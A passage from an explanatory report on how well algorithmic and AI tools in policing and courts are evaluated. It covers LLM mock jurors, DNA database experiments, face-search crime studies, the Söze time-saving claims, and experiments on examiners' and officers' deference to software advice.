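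NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* quotes Santtila as seeing a promising role for AI in supporting legal decisions. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction about reasonable doubt and respond to a change in an expert's wording. It can't show that the model's verdicts are more accurate, because the defendant is fictional and there is no true answer about whether he fired the gun. The model's caution isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a program that always answered "not guilty" would appear even more cautious.

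The 5,600 responses are also not equivalent to the verdicts of 5,600 jurors, because they came from repeated questions to one version of one model. They measure that version's tendencies precisely but reveal little about other models or longer trials. The model was more cautious when it had the critical report, but in those runs the team also told it that it was an expert juror, so the report may not explain the whole difference. Either way, whoever chose the instructions and the background reading influenced the verdict.

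*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025), a second experiment, tested three models on an invented sexual assault case. The models gave a guilty verdict in 21 per cent of 2,304 responses, compared with 49 per cent for people, although their average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher (64 per cent against 59). Both the models and the people judged a white defendant more harshly than a Black one on the same facts, and both found guilt more likely when there were five accusers instead of one. The models gave more weight than people did to how quickly the accuser had reported the assault.

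Agreement with people is poor evidence that a model judges well, because the model may have picked up the same prejudices from human writing. A juror biased against a defendant affects one trial and has to persuade the other jurors, but if every court used the same model, its bias would affect every trial.

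## Do these tools help solve crimes and clear the innocent?

Real investigations, unlike invented trials, sometimes have a known answer, so researchers can test whether police do better with a tool than without it. A useful tool would help police charge more guilty people, charge fewer innocent ones, or rule out an innocent man like Cole sooner. The fairest test is to choose at random which cases get the tool, because the two sets of cases then otherwise differ only by chance.

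Police forces more often cite the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they count as solved. In the United States, a crime normally counts as cleared once police have arrested and charged someone and passed the case to a court. Charging the wrong person therefore raises the rate as much as charging the right one. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Unsolved Shootings* (2026) examines whether the rate is a valid measure of police performance.

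### Burglaries with and without DNA

The best experiment is the DNA Field Experiment, published in 2008, which dealt mostly with burglaries. John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, worked with police in five places, including Denver and Los Angeles. Officers collected biological traces from crime scenes, and the researchers chose half the cases at random for immediate DNA testing and a database search. In the other half, the laboratory held the samples back for at least 60 days while detectives worked as usual.

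Police identified more than twice as many suspects in the tested cases and arrested twice as many, and prosecutors accepted more than twice as many cases. Detectives didn't choose which cases were tested, so they can't have produced this difference by picking the promising ones. But Roman's team counted arrests and accepted cases whether or not they were correct, so the arrest of an innocent handyman who had bled on a window frame two weeks earlier would have counted as a success.

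DNA databases may also prevent crime, because people whose profiles are on file know they are easier to catch. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, studied a large expansion of Denmark's database. Registration cut reoffending over the following year by up to 42 per cent and made police more likely to identify those who did reoffend. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2 per cent. If the chance of catching a burglar rose by a tenth, from 20 to 22 per cent, burglaries by people on file should fall by more than a fifth.

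American results point the same way but are less precise. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2016) estimated the effect on crime by using differences in when states expanded their databases. ISHI News' *DNA Databases and Crime Rates* reports that the growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by 7 to 45 per cent and property crime by 5 to 35 per cent. Bigger databases had no significant effect on arrest rates, though an earlier version of Doleac's paper (2012) found that the chance of an arrest in a new crime fell as databases grew.

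The clearance rate can fall even when a database works. Suppose a town has 100 burglaries. People in the database commit 40, of which police solve 20, and other people commit 60, of which police solve 12, so the clearance rate is 32 per cent. The database then deters half the burglaries by people in it, and police solve 12 of the remaining 20. If nothing else changes, the town now has 80 burglaries and police solve 24 of them. The clearance rate has dropped to 30 per cent, although there is less crime and police solve a larger share of the burglaries by people in the database.

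### Face search and crime rates

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment for face search. The largest study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because cities adopted the technology at different times, the study could compare the change in crime after adoption with the change over the same years in cities without it. It found declines in felony violence and homicide, with larger declines in cities that adopted early, and no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

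This design removes the effect of national trends, but not of other changes a city made at about the same time. A police department that buys face search may also be buying cameras and hiring analysts. The study measured only crime and arrests, so it also can't show whether police arrested the right people.

In a 2025 conference paper, Kim and Joo found that clearance rates fell significantly in cities that banned police face search altogether, by similar amounts across races and sexes. The timing of the bans makes this hard to interpret. San Francisco passed the first ban in 2019, and Portland and Minneapolis followed within a year of the mass protests of 2020, when their police had other reasons to solve fewer crimes. Kim and Joo take the similar falls as a challenge to the view that the technology is biased, but clearance rates can't settle that because they count mistaken arrests along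 with correct ones, and bias would mainly show up in the mistakes.

In a student thesis on Chicago, which began using face search in 2013, Gao found less vehicle theft afterwards and no link with seven other kinds of crime, including homicide and robbery. One city without a comparison group is weak evidence in either direction. The same goes for Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, in which the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, partly credits the technology for a year with only 97 murders. Together, the studies make it plausible that face search helps police somewhat, but none of them measures how many of the extra arrests were right.

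### DNA mixtures and wrongful convictions

There is better evidence that DNA testing clears people. In *Convicted by Juries, Exonerated by Science*, a 1996 Justice Department report, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck wrote that the FBI laboratory had obtained usable results in about 8,000 sexual assault cases since 1989 and had excluded the main suspect in about 2,000 of them. Police had already settled on these suspects, usually because of a witness or other evidence. Nobody knows how many of the 2,000 a jury would have convicted, and a few may have been guilty accomplices who left no DNA, but one in four is still a high rate of exclusion.

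Probabilistic genotyping can interpret DNA mixtures that analysts once had to call inconclusive. In Houston, six eyewitnesses identified Lydell Grant as the man who stabbed Aaron Scheerhoorn to death in 2010, and a jury convicted him. The victim's fingernails held a mixture of his own DNA and another man's, and the original analysis could not determine whether the other man was Grant. In 2019 Cybergenetics ran the old data through TrueAllele, which separated the two profiles and excluded Grant. A laboratory then searched the national database for the second profile and found a match to Jermarico Carter, who confessed to police. Texas's highest criminal court declared Grant innocent in 2021.

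Darryl Pinkins and Roosevelt Glenn went to prison in Indiana for a rape that five men committed in 1989. TrueAllele software separated the DNA mixtures from the victim's clothing into five men's profiles, and neither Pinkins nor Glenn matched any of them. Courts cleared Pinkins in 2016, after he had spent 24 years in prison, and Glenn the following year.

Defence lawyers pick such cases because they already doubt the conviction, so these successes don't show how often a re-run would help a prisoner. Software can also exclude a real contributor, as STRmix did twice in the NIST test. Grant's case is the stronger of the two because the same profile also led police to somebody else, who admitted the killing.

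### One examiner plus one algorithm

Researchers have also tested whether a person and a program do better together than either does alone. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues gave 57 forensic face examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Each examiner rated every pair on a scale from +3 (certain that both showed the same person) to −3 (certain that they showed different people). Four algorithms scored the same pairs.

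The team measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two different people. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect accuracy would score 1. The typical examiner scored 0.93, the typical student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. The team then put the algorithm's scores on the examiners' scale and averaged them with a single examiner's ratings. This average was typically more accurate than the algorithm alone or the averaged ratings of two examiners.

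Averaging works when the judges make different mistakes, because one judge's better judgement dilutes the other's error. If two judges each score 0.93 and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their average should score about 0.98, but if they make the same errors, it stays at 0.93. Two people probably share more mistakes than a person and a program do, which would explain why averaging a person's judgement with the algorithm's worked better than averaging two people's.

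Police work rarely meets these conditions. Phillips's examiners never saw the algorithm's scores, but an officer with a candidate list knows how the program rated the faces before she looks at them. The list also contains only people the program rated highly, so the scores do little to separate the culprit from his lookalikes.

Programs have also improved a great deal since 2018, and a simple average can reduce accuracy when one judge is much better than the other. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the average does worse than the better judge alone if the weaker one separates the two kinds of pair less than about 41 per cent as well. To benefit, a force would have to give more weight to the more accurate judge and keep checking which one that was.

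### 81 years in 30 hours

There is much less evidence for programs that read case files. The figure police quote most often comes from a trial of Söze in Avon and Somerset. Martin (2024) reported in *AI could be used to solve Britain's most notorious cold cases* that Söze reviewed all the material in 27 complex cases in 30 hours, which would have taken a person up to 81 years.

The 30 hours may be a real measurement, but Scottish Legal News' *England* gives six hours, five minutes and 55 seconds for a "data structuring analysis", which sounds like sorting the material, not assessing it. The 81 years is an estimate, because nobody did that work. Gavin Stephens, who chaired the National Police Chiefs' Council and announced the result, told reporters, "I don't know how they came up with this estimate", according to a Daily Mail article that a blog reprinted as The Coconut Whisperer's *Artificial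 Intelligence Being Used to Solve Cold Cases* (2024).

At about 1,700 working hours a year, 81 years is roughly 138,000 hours, or three years of one person's work on each case. That would make Söze about 4,600 times as fast as a person. But no force would spend that long, because detectives read selectively, and Stephens himself called the manual task impossible. The program therefore can't have saved 81 years of work. It may instead have searched material that no one would have opened, and the value of that depends on what it found.

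The press reports don't give the number of leads, how many were right, or what the program overlooked. If the 27 cases included solved ones, the force could have checked whether Söze picked out the evidence that had led to the conviction. *A Safer Future for Women and Girls*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, nonetheless presents the estimate of 81 years of detective work as the result of an evaluation, citing a Sky News story in a footnote. That story, *AI tool that can do '81 years of detective work'* (Vaughan, 2024), repeats the estimate without giving a method, so the police publication relies on a journalist's report of what the police said.

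The force's own later records describe a smaller gain. In June 2024 the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who controls the force's budget, approved a longer trial to establish "measurable benefits", according to Avon and Somerset PCC's *Final Business Case* (2024). Avon and Somerset PCC's *Governance and Scrutiny Board Minutes* (2025) record that in May 2025 the force had anecdotal evidence that Söze did seven or eight hours of a person's work in 20 minutes to an hour. That is 7 to 24 times as fast, a large gain but hundreds of times smaller than the headline implies.

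In February 2026 the commissioner approved a three-year contract for the tool. Avon and Somerset PCC's *SOZE* (2026) lists benefits such as better discovery of evidence and less reliance on specialists, but gives no figures for them. Avon and Somerset PCC's *Governance and Scrutiny Board Minutes* (2026), from the meeting where the contract was approved, note that questions remained about the measurable benefits. The force still had to finish validating the AI before signing the contract, and it planned to extend the tool to about 800 officers.

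In September 2025, someone made a freedom of information request to Avon and Somerset Police for any evaluation of its AI systems. The force replied, in *Use of AI Technologies*, that it held no evaluations and no recorded information on the systems' effects. Given the date of the request, the reply may not cover the final report on the Söze trial. By that September, the force had been paying for the trial for 11 months under a one-year contract worth £448,500.

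### Counting hours instead of outcomes

In January 2026 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, began a study of AI digital investigation tools with the consultancy Crest Advisory. According to the College's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, forces had done some internal evaluation, mostly with positive results for productivity, but there was a "need for more robust impact evaluation" before wider adoption.

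The study was due in April 2026, but its web page showed no findings on 4 June, and the College does not appear to have published a report since. The plan is to compare what the tools do and cost, learn how a few forces introduced them, and work out how to measure their impact later, so even a finished report would not show whether the tools solve more crimes. PoliceAI's rollout to every force is still due in 2027.

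Most of the promised benefits are measured in police hours. The NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) forecasts that AI will do more than six million hours of police work a year. The NPCC's *Investing in tech would free up 15 million hours of police time* (2025) makes a larger claim, starting from projects that saved 347,656 hours a year. Multiplying that by the 43 forces in England and Wales gives almost 15 million, but this estimate holds only if every force, from London's to the smallest rural one, would save as much as all the trial projects combined.

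Estimates made before officers start using a tool also tend to leave out the time they will spend checking its output. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024-2025 Police STAR Fund Project Outcomes* reports researchers' estimate that a case-file summariser could halve the time officers spend preparing files, though the researchers had not yet confirmed this in operational use. Hertfordshire's statement-writing program seems to have taken up more of officers' time than it saved, partly because they had to check its drafts.

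Saving detectives time may well help solve crimes, since they have more work than they can do. But a program that quickly produces a long list of wrong leads takes up more of their time later than it saves at first.

### The leads that nobody counts

If a detective calls the employer of a man named by a face search and learns that he was at work, she crosses him off and moves on. She usually doesn't have to record that the program was wrong. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit's police used face search 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, and that the department has no figures on how often it led to an arrest or conviction. The department is therefore unlikely to be counting false leads either.

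As an invented example, suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches and detectives investigate 150 of the people returned. They rule out 90 after a call or a visit and arrest the other 60. They release ten of those, who are innocent, and charge the remaining 50, five of whom are also innocent. The force can truthfully report 50 charges, but only 45 are correct, and if detectives would have found 25 of those culprits anyway, the searches added 20. The reported figure also doesn't show that police investigated 105 innocent people and arrested 15 of them.

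The five wrongly charged people distort the statistics most, because they count as successes until somebody proves the mistake. If one of them pleads guilty for a shorter sentence, probably nobody will look for the mistake. A missed culprit also goes unnoticed, because when a search fails to return him, the result looks the same as if police had never photographed him.

Police records can also understate how much these tools help. Police treat a face-search hit as a lead, not as evidence, so the file may mention only the witness who later picked the suspect out of a line-up, even when the program contributed to a correct arrest. This probably doesn't cancel out the errors that make the tools look better, since a force trying to justify a purchase has much more reason to look for forgotten successes than for forgotten mistakes.

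Counting properly would not be expensive. A police force could pick 100 searches at random, whatever their outcome, and have someone outside the investigation record who was on each list, whom detectives approached and how each person was ruled in or out. To find out what the program added, the force could delay the results of some searches by a few weeks in less urgent cases, as the American laboratories did with burglary samples in 2005.

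## Do investigators and forensic examiners defer to the software?

A police force that counted its false leads would know how often a program is wrong, but not how often its users notice the errors. Psychologists study this by changing what a program shows people and checking whether their judgements change.

### Twenty-three examiners and an altered list

Dror and Wertheim's experiment with fingerprint candidate lists is the most realistic of these. Its 23 participants were working examiners, all qualified to testify in court, who thought they were doing ordinary casework. This matters because people who know they are in a study of bias may behave differently.

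The examiners worked remotely, using software that let the researchers control what appeared on each screen. The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and ran each through a search program, which returned 10 or 20 candidates from a file of about 3,000 people. They then left the true match out of the list, or put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Different examiners received the same mark with its match in different places, so the prints couldn't explain any difference in how they treated the pair. Every examiner had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, for a total of 2,400 comparisons each and 55,200 in all.

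The examiners made 49 false identifications. In 37 of these, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, and the researchers suspected slips such as double clicks. The other 12 amount to about one for every 300 of the 3,680 lists the examiners worked through, though they are a tiny share of the 55,200 comparisons. A file of 3,000 people contains few close lookalikes, so the rate could be higher after a search of a national database.

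The errors clustered in the first two places on the list, whether one counts 49 or 12. This alone doesn't prove that examiners deferred to the software, because the program puts the prints most like the mark at the top, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity can't explain some of the errors, because they occurred on lists that held the true match further down. But similarity could still explain them if an examiner failed to recognise the true match, as these examiners often did, and then settled on the next most similar print, wherever it was on the list.

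A second experiment, with new prints, gives better support. The researchers shuffled some of the lists, so that a high place no longer meant a close resemblance. The examiners made 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top of the lists. In the 10-candidate lists, they made more when the order was shuffled. There were too few errors to analyse the shuffled lists separately.

The order of the list had a subtler effect on missed matches. In the first experiment, examiners missed the true match 27 per cent of the time, by excluding it or calling it inconclusive, and the rate was about the same whether it came first or last. But they spent longer on the same print when it was at the top. Quick comparisons were wrong more often, especially when the match was lower down. Examiners who took their time were about as likely to find the match wherever it appeared on the list.

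In the second and third experiments, the researchers also spread out the similarity scores so that some candidates stood out more. This had no overall effect on missed matches. Examiners didn't ignore the scores completely, because they spent longer on prints with higher scores in the third experiment. The scores also had some effects in combination with other changes, but these formed no clear pattern, and some were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

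The order of candidates probably matters more than their scores because it determines what an examiner looks at first, while she is fresh and expecting a match. The examiners in these experiments had to finish every list, but some laboratories let an examiner stop once she has found a match, as the FBI's did when its examiner settled on Brandon Mayfield. Candidates further down the list then get no attention.

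### A score of 98 and a criminal record

A face-search screen may show the operator a score for each candidate and personal details, such as previous convictions. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both on 149 American adults recruited online. The participants compared a real surveillance picture of a suspect with three candidates presented as a program's results. The researchers had found all three by searching the internet for lookalikes, so anyone who identified one of them accused an innocent person.

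In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one man as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the robbery happened, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Participants rated each face for similarity from 1 to 7 and then chose a culprit or said none of them was the culprit.

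| What the screen showed | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The random scores changed how similar the faces looked but not whom people identified. A criminal record raised the similarity rating only a little, yet the man with a record received half of the identifications.

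Oddly, participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar but didn't choose him more often. All three scores were high, so participants may have read each as an endorsement. A criminal record is a different kind of information. The final question asked who had committed the crime, and a robbery record is relevant to that, though not to whether two photographs show the same face.

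The design leaves other explanations open. All the faces in the first task were white and all those in the second were Black. Most participants were white, and people generally find it harder to compare faces of another race. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when picking out the true statements from a list of six about what they had seen, and a quarter of the identifications in the second task were of a man who had been in prison when the robbery happened. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so more attentive participants might have followed the scores more closely.

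The effect of the criminal record is an example of contextual bias, a shift in judgement caused by case information that is irrelevant to the comparison. Stewart and Kukucka summarise earlier studies that found this bias among professionals. Fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier conclusions about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. The effect was stronger for difficult fingerprints and for incomplete or distorted bite marks than for clear ones.

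Difficulty matters because bias changes a conclusion only when the evidence is near the examiner's threshold. Dror and Wertheim point out that irrelevant information can make evidence seem stronger without changing the answer, if the evidence was already well above that threshold or remains well below it. Blurred doorbell pictures are often near the threshold, unlike most clear fingerprints.

Even when the conclusion is correct, contextual bias can make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose that, on a fair reading, the likeness in the doorbell picture is 10 times as probable if Cole is the burglar as if he isn't, and that his address and his work in the street together add a factor of 5, for a combined factor of 50. If knowing the address makes the detective see a closer likeness, and she gives it a factor of 20, she arrives at 100 because she has counted the address twice. In her notes,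 she would record the likeness and the address as though they were separate points.

### Same person or two different people?

Other experiments leave out the list and ask people about one pair of faces at a time. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. About a third of the volunteers saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or a human reviewer. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

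The labels moved people's ratings by a full step on a seven-point scale, the distance between "not sure" and "somewhat certain" that the faces belong to the same person. They had the same effect whether the volunteers thought a computer or a human had supplied them, although the volunteers said they trusted human identification less. This evidence suggests that people defer to advice in general, and only slightly more, if at all, when it comes from a machine.

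Howard and his colleagues also used signal detection theory to work out how the labels affected people's answers. The method separately measures how well a person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones and how much resemblance she requires before she answers "same". The labels changed only the second. The volunteers were still looking at the faces, but a "same" label led them to accept a weaker resemblance. In the fingerprint experiment, by contrast, candidates lower down the list received less time. Telling people to look harder might therefore reduce the effect of list order, but it would probably do less to reduce the effect of a label.

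The labels in Howard's experiment were worthless, but real programs are usually right, and people then often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people on 40 pairs of faces without help and another 40 pairs with the answers of a simulated face recognition system. They told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 95 per cent of the time. People scored 82 per cent alone and 91 per cent with help, but would have scored 95 per cent by copying every answer.

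With help, people made about 3.5 errors in 40 pairs, while the system made only two. Even if people had copied both of the system's errors, at least 1.5 of their own must have come from overruling it when it was right. People who trusted the system more than their own judgment improved the most, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than it. Hancock and Carragher had found in five earlier experiments that people with help did worse than the system alone. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites another experiment in which the system was never wrong and people still made errors.

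Almost everyone in these experiments would have done better by deferring more, but that conclusion doesn't carry over to police searches. The simulated system was right on 95 of every 100 pairs, whereas in the earlier example of a gallery of a million people, only one hit in four was the culprit. A detective who followed the program as readily as these volunteers did would usually be pursuing someone innocent.

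### Two seconds per face

People also rely on a system more when the comparison is harder or they have less time. Hua and her colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's answers helped most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds.

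But when the system was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers in all three conditions. Some people abandoned correct answers they had reached on their own. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because they had the information they needed and had used it correctly. The faces were no longer on screen when the system's answer appeared, so participants could not check them again, whereas a detective normally can.

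The evidence on time pressure isn't entirely secure. Hua's team had registered and run an earlier version of the experiment with easier faces, and the results pointed the same way but weren't statistically significant. The team thinks people did too well on the easier faces to need help. If so, time pressure increases reliance mainly when the task is difficult.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's verdict changed people's ratings more when masks made the faces harder to compare. Poor pictures might also lead people to depend more on the program in police work, even though it is likely to be less reliable with such pictures.

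A warning may not prevent this. Hua and her colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60 per cent of face pairs, wrong on 20 per cent and undecided on the rest. People's answers followed its labels even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Ideally, a person would correct the system's mistakes and accept its answer when she was wrong. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes results from the few studies of people working with these systems as far from that ideal, although the system can help people catch rare mismatches.

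### Advice that fits what an officer already thinks

Unlike a volunteer comparing strangers' faces, a detective often has a theory of the case. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested how police officers treat advice that agrees or disagrees with their professional judgement. About 400 Dutch street-level officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offenders had fled, and the officer chose one of two places to intercept them. An invented AI system recommended one of the two.

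The researchers first interviewed officers to learn which place police would normally prefer. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape that way in fast cars. The researchers then randomly varied whether the system recommended this place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. When it matched normal police thinking, the average was about 5.3, whether or not it came with a reason. When it went against police thinking, the average was 4.7 without a reason and 5.0 with one, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten's team concluded that officers are less prone to automation bias than to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief.

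But trusting advice more when it agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer's own hunch about which of two routes a robber took is right 70 per cent of the time, the program is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90 per cent, of the time. When they disagree, the program is right only about 63 per cent of the time. The officer should therefore trust the program more when it agrees with her, but still follow it when it doesn't.

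This reasoning fails if her hunch is right only half the time, because the program is then right 80 per cent of the time whether or not she agrees with it, and her agreement should not affect how much she trusts it. It also fails if the program has learned from records of earlier police decisions, because the program and the officer may then share the same mistakes. Selective adherence does harm when people treat a prejudice, or a repetition of their own past decisions, as a second opinion.

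The Dutch experiment can't separate sensible agreement from harmful agreement, because neither interception point was the correct one. The published analysis also doesn't show how many officers changed their minds because of the advice. *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, describes another group of officers who chose without a recommendation, but the later article leaves that group out as unsuited to its hypotheses. The thesis also shows that in the burglary scenario officers didn't clearly see the supposedly natural interception point as closer to their own judgement, so only the robbery and the stabbing properly tested the idea.

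Explaining the software's advice doesn't seem to help much. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a predictive-policing experiment with retired officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures made the retired officers trust the AI more but didn't improve their decisions. An explanation that raises trust without helping people recognise bad advice could make over-reliance worse.

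### A low score for a teacher called El Amrani

In the best-known test of selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) asked Dutch participants to act as members of a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a member of the personnel staff and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human experts had, and described the scores to both groups as 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

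Very few of the 605 people in the first study followed the score. About 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when it came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent did so when it came from experts. A second study with 904 people also found no significant difference between the two sources.

The second study also tested for prejudice. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed this teacher, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a typically Dutch name. The paper describes this as selective adherence, but the figures for the two sources are less convincing.

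| Source of the score | Dismissed, Dutch name | Dismissed, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Most of the effect came from people who thought that human experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the gap was one percentage point. The study was too small to establish that the effect differed between the two sources, and the overall effect only just reached statistical significance at the usual threshold on a one-sided test. The study is modest evidence that people follow advice selectively, and weak evidence that they do so with software.

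The result reversed in the third study, which used 1,345 civil servants, including some from the police. They were less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm, with odds about half those for the experts' score, and less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. The survey ran in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when they gave an example of an algorithm in public use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials wary, which is plausible, but they could not test this.

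How far officials defer to software may depend partly on recent events. A force that has just had to apologise for a wrongful arrest may be careful for a while, and a run of correct results may make its officers careless again.

The tasks differ a good deal, which may explain why the school experiments look inconsistent with the face-matching ones, in which advice had a strong effect. The written evaluation in the school experiments was easy to understand, so participants had a good reason to reject the score. When people compare two unfamiliar faces, their only evidence against the label is a vague impression of difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow algorithms more than they follow human experts. Their participants did not, and neither did Howard's volunteers.

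The paper also cites two experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether people under arrest would reoffend. Participants were more inclined to follow a program when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white one as low risk. This task is closer to a criminal case than choosing between three teachers, but the participants were again not officials.

### Six analysts and a faulty chart

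The study closest to real investigative work is also one of the smallest. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six analysts from Britain's National Crime Agency use a program called LATIS. The analysts use a national database of about 37,000 cases to identify sexual offences by strangers that the same person may have committed. Given one offence, LATIS ranks others by the probability that they are linked to it, based on how the offender behaved, the place, the date, the time of day and the victim's age.

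Each analyst worked through two or three real but unfamiliar series of crimes while the researchers recorded their eye movements and mouse clicks. Across 16 sessions, the analysts looked most at each case's reference number, which they used to look up the full details elsewhere. They could also open a grid that compared the offender's behaviour in two crimes without using the program's predictions, and they opened it at least ten times in 12 of the sessions. The analysts evidently treated the program's ranking as a set of suggestions to check.

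The researchers also accidentally ran a small test of over-reliance. One of the program's charts displayed incorrect data, and the participants noticed and said so. The error was fairly easy to catch because they had the underlying information in front of them and were used to working with it, but over-reliant users would have missed this sort of error.

Analysts varied a lot in how much they checked. One kept the grid open for 47 minutes in total during the first session, then opened it only once in each of the next two, for 19 and 11 seconds. This doesn't necessarily mean the analyst grew complacent, because the first series was more complicated than the others and the analyst may have done the checking in another database. The six analysts were also volunteers working with two researchers in the room, so they were probably more careful than usual. Eye-tracking showed that analysts stopped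 reading the probabilities partway down the list of 20, just as the fingerprint examiners spent less time on the lower candidates.

Every list contained at least one crime that really was linked, and the researchers didn't plant any misleading rankings, so the study can't show how often analysts would accept a wrong link. The researchers were testing whether the program was usable, and several of them had helped build it.

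### Automation bias or selective adherence?

The evidence on police officers fits selective adherence better than automation bias, although neither is firmly established. The Dutch officers compared the recommendation with their own professional knowledge, and the British analysts checked the rankings against other records, so neither group behaved as though the program must be right. The best evidence of automation bias among professionals comes from the fingerprint examiners, but even their bias was limited. The order of a list affected their attention and contributed to a small number of errors, while the scores had little effect.

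Prior beliefs may explain much of the difference. An officer who knows how robbers usually escape can compare the advice with that knowledge. An examiner looking at a smudged mark has no expectation about which stranger left it, so the program's ranking can create one. The same person could therefore show automation bias early in a case, when there is no suspect, and selective adherence later, after she has settled on one. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments followed anyone through both stages.

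Expertise seems to offer less protection than one might hope. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the only study to compare experts with novices directly found that biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, but many people who run face searches aren't trained examiners. Only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training, and staff at seven American government agencies ran nearly 60,000 searches without any. Untrained volunteers are a reasonable substitute for these users, though they have less practice and much less at stake.

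More importantly, none of these experiments tested working detectives on real cases. No participant was deciding whom to arrest under pressure from a victim and a supervisor. The fingerprint examiners came closest because they believed the work was real, but a detective combines their conclusion with everything else she knows. The experiments also used scores, rankings and short recommendations. None tested a fluent written summary of a case, which gives the reader no score to distrust and no second candidate to compare.

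Selective adherence would also be hard to spot in a case file, because the officer would appear to have used her own judgement. In Cole's case, the detective passed over the top-ranked man and settled on Cole, who lived six streets away and had worked in the road. If she chose him because of those connections, the search result supports her suspicion less than it seems to. Suppose one person in 20 on the police database has a similar connection to any given burglary, such as an address nearby or a past job in the street. The chance that a list of 20 innocent lookalikes includes at least one such person is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20).

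## How do jurors and judges treat a program's output?

If Cole's case reaches trial, the jury will hear the program's result from the scientist who reports the likelihood ratio. Lawyers have two opposite fears. Jurors may be so impressed by the number that they neglect everything else, as Laurence Tribe warned in 1971, or they may not understand it and ignore good evidence. Psychologists test both fears by giving volunteers, called mock jurors, a short account of a trial, changing one detail for some of them, and comparing the verdicts.

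### Ten or a hundred thousand

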